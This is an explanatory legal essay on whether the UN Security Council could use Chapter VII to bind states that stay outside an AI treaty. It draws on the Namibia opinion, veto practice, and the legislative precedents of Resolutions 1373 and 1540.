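# Binding States Outside an AI Treaty Through the UN Security Council

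## How a Security Council decision binds a state that has signed nothing

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security, while the Council can give orders. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force in response to a threat to the peace. Its decisions bind all 193 UN members, including those that opposed them.

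This power matters for artificial intelligence because an agreement to limit the technology binds only its members. Suppose a group of states agree not to train AI systems beyond a certain capability, for fear that somebody will build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. A holdout is a state that has the means to exceed that limit and either refuses to join or joins and later leaves. A single holdout could defeat the limit, since the danger from superintelligence would not depend much on which country had built it. Well before a holdout built it, members who saw that state pressing ahead would have less reason to keep holding back.

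Treaty law gives those members little help. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it "without its consent". Article 35 requires that the parties intend to place the obligation on the outsider and that the outsider accept it expressly and in writing. Article 38 leaves open one other path, custom, through which a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders if states generally follow it and regard it as law. But custom usually forms slowly, and international lawyers generally accept that a state can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while it forms. A government that had refused to sign an AI agreement would presumably object from the start.

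### From a threat to the peace to a binding order

The Security Council's power to bind a state that never signed an AI treaty also rests on that state's consent, which it gave earlier by joining a different treaty, the United Nations Charter. In Article 25, members agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", without knowing in advance what those decisions will be.

Before issuing a Chapter VII order, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, or that somebody has already broken the peace or committed aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council does not have to find that anyone has broken the law. To act on AI, the Council would have to agree that a certain kind of AI development, or one state's project, endangers international peace, which would be the first hard political judgment.

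Once it has made that finding, the Council can choose measures short of force under Article 41. The Charter's list includes interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic ties. The list is open-ended, and the Council has since used Article 41 to freeze assets and to set up a criminal tribunal. A ban on selling AI chips to a named state would fall well within the original wording.

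Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that non-military measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it does not have to try sanctions first. The drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council through special agreements under Article 43, but no state has concluded one. In practice the Council authorises willing states to use force, whereas every member has a duty to carry out sanctions.

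Under Article 48, the Council also decides whether all UN members or only some must carry out its measures. It could address an order on AI hardware only to the states that make or host the hardware.

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a holdout's most natural objection would be that this covers what its companies train on its own soil. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which include sanctions on a named state. The holdout would have a stronger argument if the Council laid down a rule for all states at once, because it could argue that such a rule enforces nothing against anyone and so falls outside the exception.

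Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* expressly makes its rules on successive treaties subject to that priority. A state that had promised in a trade agreement to keep its chip exports open could not rely on that agreement to go on supplying a country under a Council embargo. Nor could a state escape a Council decision by leaving the AI agreement. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw on notice, but the Charter has no withdrawal clause, and a Council decision applies to a state for as long as it is a UN member.

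### Telling an order from a request

Resolutions mix binding paragraphs with appeals, and the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. The leading authority is the *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, usually called the Namibia opinion. South Africa had governed Namibia, then known as South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

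The International Court of Justice has held that Article 25 covers the Council's decisions generally, rejecting an objection that it covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Court relied on the text of the Charter, in which Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without qualification and stands outside Chapter VII, directly after the article on the Council's general responsibilities. Article 25 would also be superfluous if it covered enforcement alone, because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement measures binding.

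Another objection was that the Council had only urged states to act, not ordered them to. The judges replied that whether a resolution is binding must be decided case by case, from its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal effect. On that test they held the key paragraphs of Resolution 276 binding, although one begins "Calls upon". They gave weight to an earlier resolution on the same territory, in which the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25. By eleven votes to four, the Court concluded that UN members had to recognise the illegality of South Africa's presence and avoid dealings that implied otherwise. It added that a Council decision binds members that voted against it and members with no seat on the Council. Article 25 does not bind states outside the UN, but membership has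 grown and few such states remain.

The verb is therefore strong evidence of what the Council meant, but it does not settle the matter alone. Olvera Amado's *Binding or Not?* describes the Namibia test as still controversial, partly because its criteria are unclear, and governments disagree about whether particular resolutions are binding. In March 2024, the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in Resolution 2728, which the United States called non-binding. According to the meeting record that Wang cites in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (2025), China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen said it was binding.

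To avoid that argument, drafters typically identify a threat to the peace, write "Acting under Chapter VII", and begin each obligation with "Decides that all States shall". The Council used this formula in Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. It used weaker language in Resolution 1887 of 2009, whose text is in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), when it addressed states outside the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Their situation is close to that of an AI holdout. The Council called upon them to join the treaty and, until they did, "to adhere to its terms". It did not invoke Chapter VII or use the word "decides" for any of this, so on the Namibia test that paragraph looks like a request.

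A state that believes the Council has exceeded its powers has no reliable place to appeal. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of other UN organs. It still considered South Africa's objections to the resolutions, because it could not answer the question before it otherwise. In a future case, the Court could therefore issue an opinion that is awkward for the Council, but it could not annul the Council's decision.

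### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Until 1965, the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven.

Two drafts failed at a single Council meeting on 30 October 2026, one under each part of this rule. According to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), an American draft on the future of the Western Sahara mission won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. A competing Russian draft then won three votes, with the United States against and eleven members abstaining. That draft was six votes short, so the American vote did not affect the result. Nor was that vote a veto under the definition in the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), which counts a permanent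 member's negative vote as a veto only when the draft has enough support to pass. A permanent member can block a draft even when a large majority supports it. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran that had eleven votes in favour, as Massoud reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

Almost from the start, the Security Council has allowed a resolution to pass when a permanent member abstains, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five to vote yes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet representative said that voting against a draft on Spain would make its adoption impossible, and abstained so that it could pass. Dozens of similar cases followed. South Africa challenged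 the practice in the Namibia proceedings, pointing out that two permanent members had abstained on the resolution that asked for the International Court of Justice's opinion. The Court answered that the Council had consistently treated abstention as no bar to adoption, that UN members had generally accepted this, and that a permanent member that wants to block a text "has only to cast a negative vote".

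A resolution can even pass with no permanent member in favour. In 1973, Resolution 344 on a Middle East peace conference passed with ten votes, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. This makes an AI resolution easier to pass, because the United States and China would only have to refrain from vetoing it, without endorsing it or defending it at home as their own policy.

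The Charter's rule against judging one's own case does not cover Chapter VII. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), which concerns settlement through regional bodies. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) notes that these obligatory abstentions "do not affect the veto of Chapter VII decisions". A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

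The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain has almost fallen out of use, even under Chapter VI. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counted only six states that had ever abstained for this reason, most recently Argentina in June 1960. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring that the coming referendum in Crimea could have no validity. The draft fell within Chapter VI, according to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*. The Council voted without discussing whether Russia should abstain.

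Some governments want to revive the duty to abstain. Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on 27 March 2026 that would define who counts as a "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). Reviving the duty would make it harder for a permanent member to block a call for negotiation or inquiry in its own dispute, but it would not change the veto over sanctions and force. Extending the duty to Chapter VII would require amending the Charter, and under Article 108 an amendment takes effect only if every permanent member ratifies it.

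### Which holdouts the power can reach

The Council could impose a general duty on AI, which would bind all states, name no culprit and have no end date. For example, it might require every government to forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power. The Council could also impose country sanctions, which all states must apply against one named state, as with North Korea and Iran. For AI, these might ban the sale of advanced chips to the named state until it closed a particular project.

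A general duty depends on the holdout's own government to pass a law and enforce it. Other states carry out country sanctions, so these can still hurt a government that ignores them, but the Council has to accuse that government by name and its allies on the Council have to let the accusation pass. A general duty also binds the states that vote for it. If the United States and China had already accepted the same limits in a treaty, the duty would add little to their obligations. Otherwise, they would be voting to restrict their own laboratories.

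Many of the states outside an AI agreement would have little AI capacity and may never have refused to join. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's review of prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven wealthy democracies of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred states were party to none. A state with little AI capacity becomes a holdout once it can break the limit, most plausibly because a foreign company builds a large data centre there. A general duty suits this case well because it would already apply when the company arrived. The obstacle is more likely to be a shortage of officials who can enforce the rule than a government determined to defy it.

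A middle power with chips or talent is harder to sanction. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips use, so both matter to AI even though neither has a veto. The Council can legally bind such a state against its will, but only if none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. A middle power with one committed protector among those five is therefore about as safe from sanctions as the protector itself. Sanctions would also hurt the states imposing them if they relied on the target's products. Article 50 of the United Nations Charter gives those states a right to consult the Council about their losses but doesn't promise compensation.

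Any permanent member can veto both a general duty and sanctions on a particular country, so the Council cannot use Chapter VII against the United States or China, the two leading AI developers, unless they allow it. A permanent member that let a general duty pass would be bound by it like any other state. It could not repeal the duty alone, because repeal requires a new resolution, which any of the other four could veto. If that member later broke the duty, however, it could veto sanctions against itself.

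## Resolution 1373 and the dispute over whether the Council may legislate

The Security Council first imposed a general duty this broad on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. Resolution 1373 ordered every government to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Negotiating and adopting it took little more than 48 hours, according to Talmon (2005), in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of an article on the Council as a world legislature. The United States opened talks with the other four permanent members on 26 September and circulated a draft to the whole Council the next day, but nobody consulted the states outside the Council. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on the 28th, in a five-minute public meeting where no member explained its vote.

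The operative part of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* uses the standard wording of a binding order. It required states to criminalise the wilful provision or collection of funds for terrorist acts, whether by their nationals or by anyone on their territory. It also required them to freeze without delay the funds of people who commit, attempt or take part in such acts, and barred states from supporting terrorists.

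Several of these duties came almost unchanged from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, a treaty of December 1999. Only four states had joined it by September 2001, too few to bring it into force. The Council made the core of the treaty binding on all states, which is roughly what the members of an AI agreement would hope for. It called upon states to join the treaty itself as soon as possible, but did not order them to. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, now counts 188 parties and credits the resolution with the increase. That is plausible, since a state already bound by a treaty's main duties gives up little by ratifying it, though the shock of the attacks would have led many states to join anyway.

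To monitor compliance, the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) records that states had to send the committee a first report within 90 days. Further reports were due on a timetable set by the committee. Experts review the reports, and the committee pairs governments that lack money or expertise with others that can help. More than fifty states expressed interest in such help in the early years. The committee has no power to impose sanctions.

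Most states reported at first, but Talmon found that many that claimed to have carried out the resolution had done nothing. Some pointed to their existing laws on money laundering, which do not cover a donor who gives lawfully earned money to a terrorist group. The Council had also not defined terrorism, because governments had never agreed on a definition. Syria used the definition in an Arab convention that exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation, so it left out groups such as Hamas. India's government, by contrast, used the resolution to push through the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2002. According to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, Home Minister L.K. Advani told parliament that the resolution made it India's duty to pass the act.

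### Why lawyers called it legislation

The Council had already stretched its powers in the 1990s, when it ran territories, drew a border, set up war crimes tribunals and ruled on compensation. But *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) points out that until 2001 its measures were all tied to a conflict in a particular place. They were meant to restore peace there and would in principle lapse once they had done so.

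Talmon illustrates the breadth of Resolution 1373 by comparing it with Resolution 1390, which the Council passed four months later. Both order states, in nearly the same words, to freeze funds, but Resolution 1390 applies to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their associates, while Resolution 1373 applies to anyone, anywhere, who commits a terrorist act. Resolution 1373 also has no end date, and nobody can say when the fight against terrorism will be over. Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that with this resolution the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history.

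Few governments objected at first. When the Council debated terrorism in January 2002, delegates from 37 states spoke about the resolution and none objected that the Council was making law, not even Mexico, which had earlier complained that the Council exceeded its powers by creating the tribunals. Musmeci warns against reading too much into the lack of objections, because the Council had given other states no chance to comment beforehand and few wanted to be seen quarrelling over counter-terrorism so soon after the attacks.

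### The Charter's text and two rulings

In *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), Paul Szasz welcomed the change. In a passage that Musmeci quotes, he wrote that traditional ways of making international law had "lagged behind the urgent requirements of the new millennium". In 2004, Eric Rosand also saw the change as an innovative use of Chapter VII, but he conceded that the case for it was mostly pragmatic.

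Talmon made the fuller legal case for Council legislation. Article 39 of the Charter refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a particular place. In January 1992 the Council's members had described the spread of weapons of mass destruction in general as such a threat. The word "measures" in Article 41 is broad enough to include general rules. Talmon also argues that if the Council can make states freeze the money of everyone behind one attack, it can make them do so for every attack. This last step is the weakest, because a power to deal with single cases does not automatically include a power to write rules for all future ones, and national constitutions usually give those two jobs to different bodies.

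Both sides can cite the Tadić ruling of 1995. Duško Tadić, a defendant before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. The tribunal's appeals chamber disagreed, confirming that Article 41 allows any measure short of force and adding that a threat to the peace is more of a political concept than a legal one. But the judges also wrote that the law binds the Council, and that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense of a body with formal power to enact laws for everyone subject to international law. They were also judging the legality of their own court, which the Council had created in response to a particular war. Tadić therefore supports giving the Council wide discretion over how to respond to a specific threat, but gives little guidance on whether it may make rules for threats in general.

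Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Charter gives each UN organ its own role and that the Council's is "essentially reactive". Björn Elberling argued in 2005 that the Council was taking over the work of the General Assembly, whose role under Article 13 includes encouraging the development of international law. Musmeci, who reports both arguments, agrees that the Council may do only what a specific peace-enforcement operation strictly requires.

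The text of the Charter supports Elberling's argument less than it seems to. Article 13 allows the Assembly only to commission studies and make recommendations, so the Assembly has no lawmaking power for the Council to take. The critics' stronger argument is that the drafters gave no UN body an express power to legislate for the world and are unlikely to have intended the word "measures" to include one.

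The International Court of Justice came closest to the issue in the 1992 Lockerbie case. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Scotland. Libya answered that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft, let it try the men itself, and it asked the Court for interim protection. Before the Court ruled, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request, holding that the duty to obey the Council appeared at first sight to cover this order and that, under Article 103, the duty prevailed over any right under the Montreal Convention.

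Talmon notes, however, that Article 103 applies only if the Council had the power to give the order. The order in Lockerbie was also addressed to one named state, and the Court made only a preliminary finding.

Without a ruling on whether the Council may impose general duties, its power to do so depends largely on what states accept. Hurd, in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, observes that people interpret the legal limits on the Council in light of what it has done before, so each resolution that goes unchallenged makes the next one easier to defend. IILJ's panel report *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006) notes, however, that states could refuse to comply if the Council stretched its powers beyond credibility.

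### What even the defenders would not allow

Talmon thinks the Council may legislate, but only where the duty it imposes has a genuine link to international peace. It could not set the width of every state's territorial waters or regulate banking in general. An AI agreement's limits on the most dangerous systems would probably pass this test, while clauses on copyright or jobs would not. Talmon also thinks the Council may not impose a whole treaty, because treaties contain administrative provisions that are not needed to address a threat to the peace. The Council would have to select the main duties, as it did in Resolution 1373 in 2001.

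Talmon also treats Council legislation as an emergency measure, justified only when a treaty or customary law would come too late. In practice this restrains the Council very little, since the Council itself judges what is urgent. Talmon would also require the Council to hear any UN member that wants to comment on a draft, partly because it cannot in practice force an unpopular law on the membership.

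The limit that matters most for AI comes from Article 26, which requires the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to UN members. Talmon reads this as only a power to recommend, so in his view the Council cannot forbid all states to develop or possess a type of weapon, though it can disarm a single state whose past conduct makes its weapons a threat, as it did with Iraq in 1991. He also thinks Article 26 would prevent the Council from cancelling states' right to withdraw from the NPT. Szasz took the opposite view on both points.

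A cap on AI training is not obviously a regulation of armaments, because companies build the same systems for ordinary commercial use. If supporters of a cap presented advanced AI as a weapon, they could more easily show a threat to the peace, but opponents could reply that Article 26 leaves general limits on weapons to voluntary agreement. The argument that developers might lose control of the systems would be less open to that objection.

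### An exemption that had to be renewed

In July 2002 the Council used Chapter VII to protect the personnel of a permanent member, the United States, from the new International Criminal Court. The United States had not joined the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and did not want the court to try Americans serving in UN operations. It vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia and put other missions in doubt. On 12 July the Council gave way and unanimously adopted Resolution 1422.

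In the resolution, the Council asked the court to suspend for twelve months any case against personnel from states outside the Rome Statute over their conduct in operations that the UN had set up or authorised. It also ordered UN members to do nothing inconsistent with that request. Talmon counts the resolution as legislation because it covered an open-ended class of people, although, unlike Resolution 1373, it had an expiry date.

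Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the Council ask for a twelve-month delay. Many governments said that this meant a delay in a specific case, and that a blanket request amounted to rewriting the treaty without its members' consent. Canada and others added that the Council had not identified any threat to the peace. Talmon replies that, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Council's request would override the Rome Statute if peace required it, but the critics' complaint was that peace did not require it.

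The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003, in Resolution 1487, with twelve votes in favour and France, Germany and Syria abstaining. A year later the United States sought another renewal. By then photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had become public, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan publicly urged the Council to refuse. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft on 23 June 2004.

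This defeat was possible because the exemption lapsed every year, so opponents only had to withhold their votes. If the United States had obtained a permanent exemption in 2002, it could have vetoed any repeal. States negotiating a general duty on AI would have the same reason to resist permanent exemptions, such as those for military systems or laboratories already above the limit.

### Whether the Council has stopped

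Wang takes a position between the two camps, arguing that resolutions such as 1373 bind states but do not show that the Council has a legislative power. Wang calls them instances of *détournement de pouvoir*, the French administrative law term for using a power for something other than its proper purpose, but maintains that they are still within the Council's powers. This is a little awkward, since such misuse is a ground for annulling a decision in French law. Wang's position does fit the behaviour of many governments, which have accepted particular resolutions while denying that the Council may make law whenever it likes.

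Wang also says that the Council has largely refrained from such resolutions over the past decade, having learned from the objections to Resolution 1540 in 2004. This is hard to reconcile with the Council's record, at least on terrorism. In September 2014, when the Islamic State group held large parts of Iraq and Syria, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2178. It required states to criminalise travelling abroad, or attempting to, in order to commit terrorist acts or train for them, as well as paying for such travel. In 2001 the Council had borrowed from an existing treaty, but according to Musmeci, neither a treaty nor general international law covered the subject of the 2014 resolution, so the Council was creating entirely new duties.

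Resolution 2178 falls just outside Wang's decade, but Resolution 2396 of December 2017 falls within it. Resolution 2396 required states to develop systems for collecting airline passenger and biometric data, an expensive and intrusive demand on governments. Musmeci counts four legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019 and finds that states widely welcomed them as a proportionate response to an urgent threat.

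Wang's argument is stronger outside counter-terrorism. Musmeci also concludes from the 2004 debate that states are less willing to accept general duties on other subjects. The Council's response to COVID-19 supports this view. In 2014 it had called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to the peace, but in 2020 it described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI. It did not order governments to take measures against the disease itself in either case. All five permanent members were willing to condemn Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, but a pandemic gave them no common enemy, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control might not either.

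## Resolution 1540: a duty on every state, aimed at non-state actors

The Council's nearest precedent for restricting a dangerous technology worldwide is Resolution 1540, which it adopted on 28 April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. The existing treaties on these weapons dealt mainly with governments and did too little to control private dealers. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a network that supplied other countries' nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by an American think tank, traces the resolution to such private suppliers and to fears of terrorism after 2001. The resolution's duties applied to every state, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the NPT.

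### What the resolution orders

The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, opens with a finding that the spread of these weapons and their means of delivery threatens international peace. It names no country, and each of its first five operative paragraphs begins with "Decides".

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons. A government can comply with that by refraining, but paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.

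Paragraph 3 requires the most work. States must account for sensitive items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport. They must protect the items physically, police their borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports. The export rules must also cover goods that only pass through the country, the financing and shipping of a sale, and the end user, with penalties for violations. A country with a chemical industry or a large port therefore needs a licensing office, trained customs officers and prosecutors who know the subject.

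A footnote in *UN Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition depends on state authorisation rather than ownership. An employee of a state laboratory who sells centrifuge designs on the side is a non-state actor, but a private contractor that builds missiles for its government is not. An AI resolution with a similar definition would not cover a government's own project.

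The export controls in paragraph 3 go further than the resolution's stated aim, because the paragraph does not mention non-state actors. It requires states to prevent "proliferation", which can also mean a sale to another government. Spain, one of the sponsors, defended the word because of this broader meaning. After the vote, Pakistan maintained that the preamble limited the whole resolution to terrorists and other non-state actors.

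In paragraph 4 the Council set up a committee of all fifteen members, for no more than two years, to report on how states were carrying out the resolution. It called upon states to send the committee a first report within six months. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the NPT or to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The resolution also may not alter the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or of its counterpart for chemical weapons.

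In the remaining paragraphs, the Council uses softer verbs. It encourages national lists of controlled goods, invites richer states to help poorer ones, and calls for cooperation against trafficking. In paragraph 11, it says it intends to monitor the resolution closely and to take any "further decisions" this may require.

### A draft from the permanent members

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, an American draft circulated among the five permanent members from December. They debated it for months before opening the discussion to the ten elected members. Germany, then an elected member, said the sponsors had drafted the text internally for six months, and that it was improved over four weeks once others had seen it. The process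 was much slower than for Resolution 1373, which had taken about two days.

China used the talks to remove a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of suspect ships and aircraft. China did not want the Council to endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary interdiction scheme that the United States had launched in 2003. The final text calls only for "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law. Minutes after the vote, the American delegate cited that call as support for the initiative and urged all states to join.

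Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for a public debate before the vote, and the Council held it on 22 April 2004. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), more than a quarter of the UN's 191 members asked to speak, for four minutes each. New Zealand's delegate said the Council had to dispel any impression that a small group was drafting laws for everyone else behind closed doors. The debate came close to the hearing that Talmon would require before the Council legislates, although the permanent members had already settled most of the text.

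### What the critics wanted

Almost every speaker agreed that terrorists might seek these weapons and that the treaties left a gap. Iran, Indonesia and others denied that the Council could fill that gap by legislating. In the afternoon session, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt said the Charter gave the Council no legislative authority, and Mexico worried about the precedent the resolution would set for other new subjects. Algeria agreed with Egypt about the Charter but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent danger.

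Pakistan, which had a vote, made the most detailed case. Its delegate argued that the danger was real but not imminent, and so not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He feared that the phrase "combat by all means" could be used to justify force, and that the committee might harass states for being outside the NPT. He also objected to giving oversight of nuclear weapons to a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes.

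India had no seat on the Council. Its delegate asked who would "monitor the monitors" and said India would not accept duties from treaties it had not signed. India also opposed letting the Council set norms on export controls, which it believed had often denied technology to responsible countries. The delegate added that Resolution 1373 had produced a heavy reporting burden without matching results.

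Iran's delegate, by contrast, criticised the draft for failing to require states outside the weapons treaties to join them. Syria made a related point by naming Israel as the only state in its region outside the NPT. The sponsors could not satisfy both these governments and Pakistan, and they needed Pakistan's vote for unanimity.

States also disagreed over whether the resolution should refer to Chapter VII. Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 already made Council decisions binding, so the reference was unnecessary or could at least be limited to the first three paragraphs. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, also wanted the Council to act without invoking Chapter VII. Under the reasoning of the Namibia opinion, Brazil and Algeria were right about the law. The sponsors wanted the reference in order to remove any doubt and to show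 how seriously they took the threat.

Britain's delegate replied that the draft was "not about coercion or enforcement" but about cooperation, and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Wang reads this as a denial that the resolution was legislation, though the delegate did not quite say so and also stressed that the duties would be binding. Spain, a fellow sponsor, said openly that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore consult widely and seek consensus.

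### What the sponsors conceded

The sponsors revised the draft three times. The changes can be traced by comparing the two debates with the final text.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group the binding paragraphs together | Pakistan | Paragraphs 1 to 5 |
| Rule out retroactive use | Pakistan | "Henceforth" added to the preamble |
| Put no pressure on states to join treaties | Pakistan | Treaty references limited to existing parties |
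| Ask all states to promote the treaties, including those outside them | European Union | Not accepted |
| Give the committee more than six months | European Union, Canada, Chile | Up to two years |
| Give disarmament a place in the operative text | Germany | Preamble only |
| Drop Chapter VII or narrow its scope | Brazil, Algeria | Not accepted |
| List the materials to be controlled | Peru, South Africa | No common list |

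Pakistan's gains protected its position as a holdout. The word "henceforth" mattered to Pakistan because its nationals had just been caught running a nuclear supply network, but the wording on treaties mattered more. The European Union had wanted every state to promote the weapons treaties, whereas paragraph 8 asks states to promote only those "to which they are parties". The Council therefore did not even ask India, Pakistan or Israel to join the NPT.

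The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April, according to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Spain, Romania and the Philippines sponsored it. China voted for it but was not a sponsor. Britain's ambassador stressed that the duties bound the permanent members like everyone else, but they were a light burden for these five nuclear powers because none of them affected their arsenals.

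### What changed for India, Pakistan and Israel

New Zealand saw early on that the resolution would restrain states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the main weapons treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel had never accepted the NPT's rules on nuclear exports. From April 2004, the resolution bound them to control such exports and to stop private dealers.

Resolution 1540 did not require states to give up any weapons. After voting in favour, Pakistan's delegate said Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections", and would go on developing its nuclear and missile forces. No other member contradicted him. A state outside an AI treaty might accept a similar bargain, in which it controls who else obtains its chips or models but continues its own AI programme.

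Pakistan's parliament passed the Export Control on Goods, Technologies, Material and Equipment related to Nuclear and Biological Weapons and their Delivery Systems Act in September 2004. India followed in 2005 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act. The preamble to the Indian act describes India as a nuclear weapon state, a status it does not have under the NPT. India's parliament added an explicit ban on financing to the act only in 2022, although paragraph 2 of the resolution had required states to prohibit financing since 2004.

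It is hard to say how much of this the resolution caused. Pakistan was under pressure over the Khan network and told the Council it was already improving its controls. India said it had a national policy of controlling such exports. Israel announced during the debate that it had recently adopted new rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The resolution at least gave all three a reason to put controls into law that did not involve accepting the NPT.

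India now promotes the resolution it criticised. In February 2026 it trained more than twenty officials from nine countries in export controls and the resolution's requirements, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). This was the second course in an annual series.

### Counting reports and measures

Most governments reported early, but reporting then declined. The 1540 Committee, set up under paragraph 4 of the resolution, found that 161 states had submitted 77 per cent of all reports between 2004 and 2008. Only 76 states sent any between 2009 and 2015. First reports were due by October 2004. By March 2023, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted one, and the committee's chair told the Council that no new first reports had arrived during the reporting period, according to a United Nations text of the briefing. Security Council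 Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) still put the total at 185 in March 2026.

The committee's experts record each country's laws and measures in a table called a matrix. The committee's 2016 review covered the matrices of all 193 UN members. Wang cites the review's total of 64,076 possible measures and describes them as measures the committee proposed. That total is exactly 332 per member, so it appears to count the entries in all the matrices together, not separate demands.

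Recorded measures had risen by seven per cent worldwide over the previous five years, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016). That is slow for a resolution the Council had justified as urgent, and some of the increase may come from better record-keeping rather than new laws.

The next review appeared on 29 November 2022. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2025), the review found that states had strengthened their prohibitions overall, but that some still lacked the money, expertise or legal framework to comply, and that full implementation would take a long time. The next day the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, though Germany had hoped in 2004 that the committee would finish its work in two years. The resolution also ordered another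 review by December 2027 and one more before the mandate expires.

The committee has recently had trouble filling its posts. Council members did not agree on committee chairs until 29 May 2025, which delayed the annual briefing from the first quarter to August. In March 2026 the committee again had no chair, and the United States briefed the Council instead. Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in both years.

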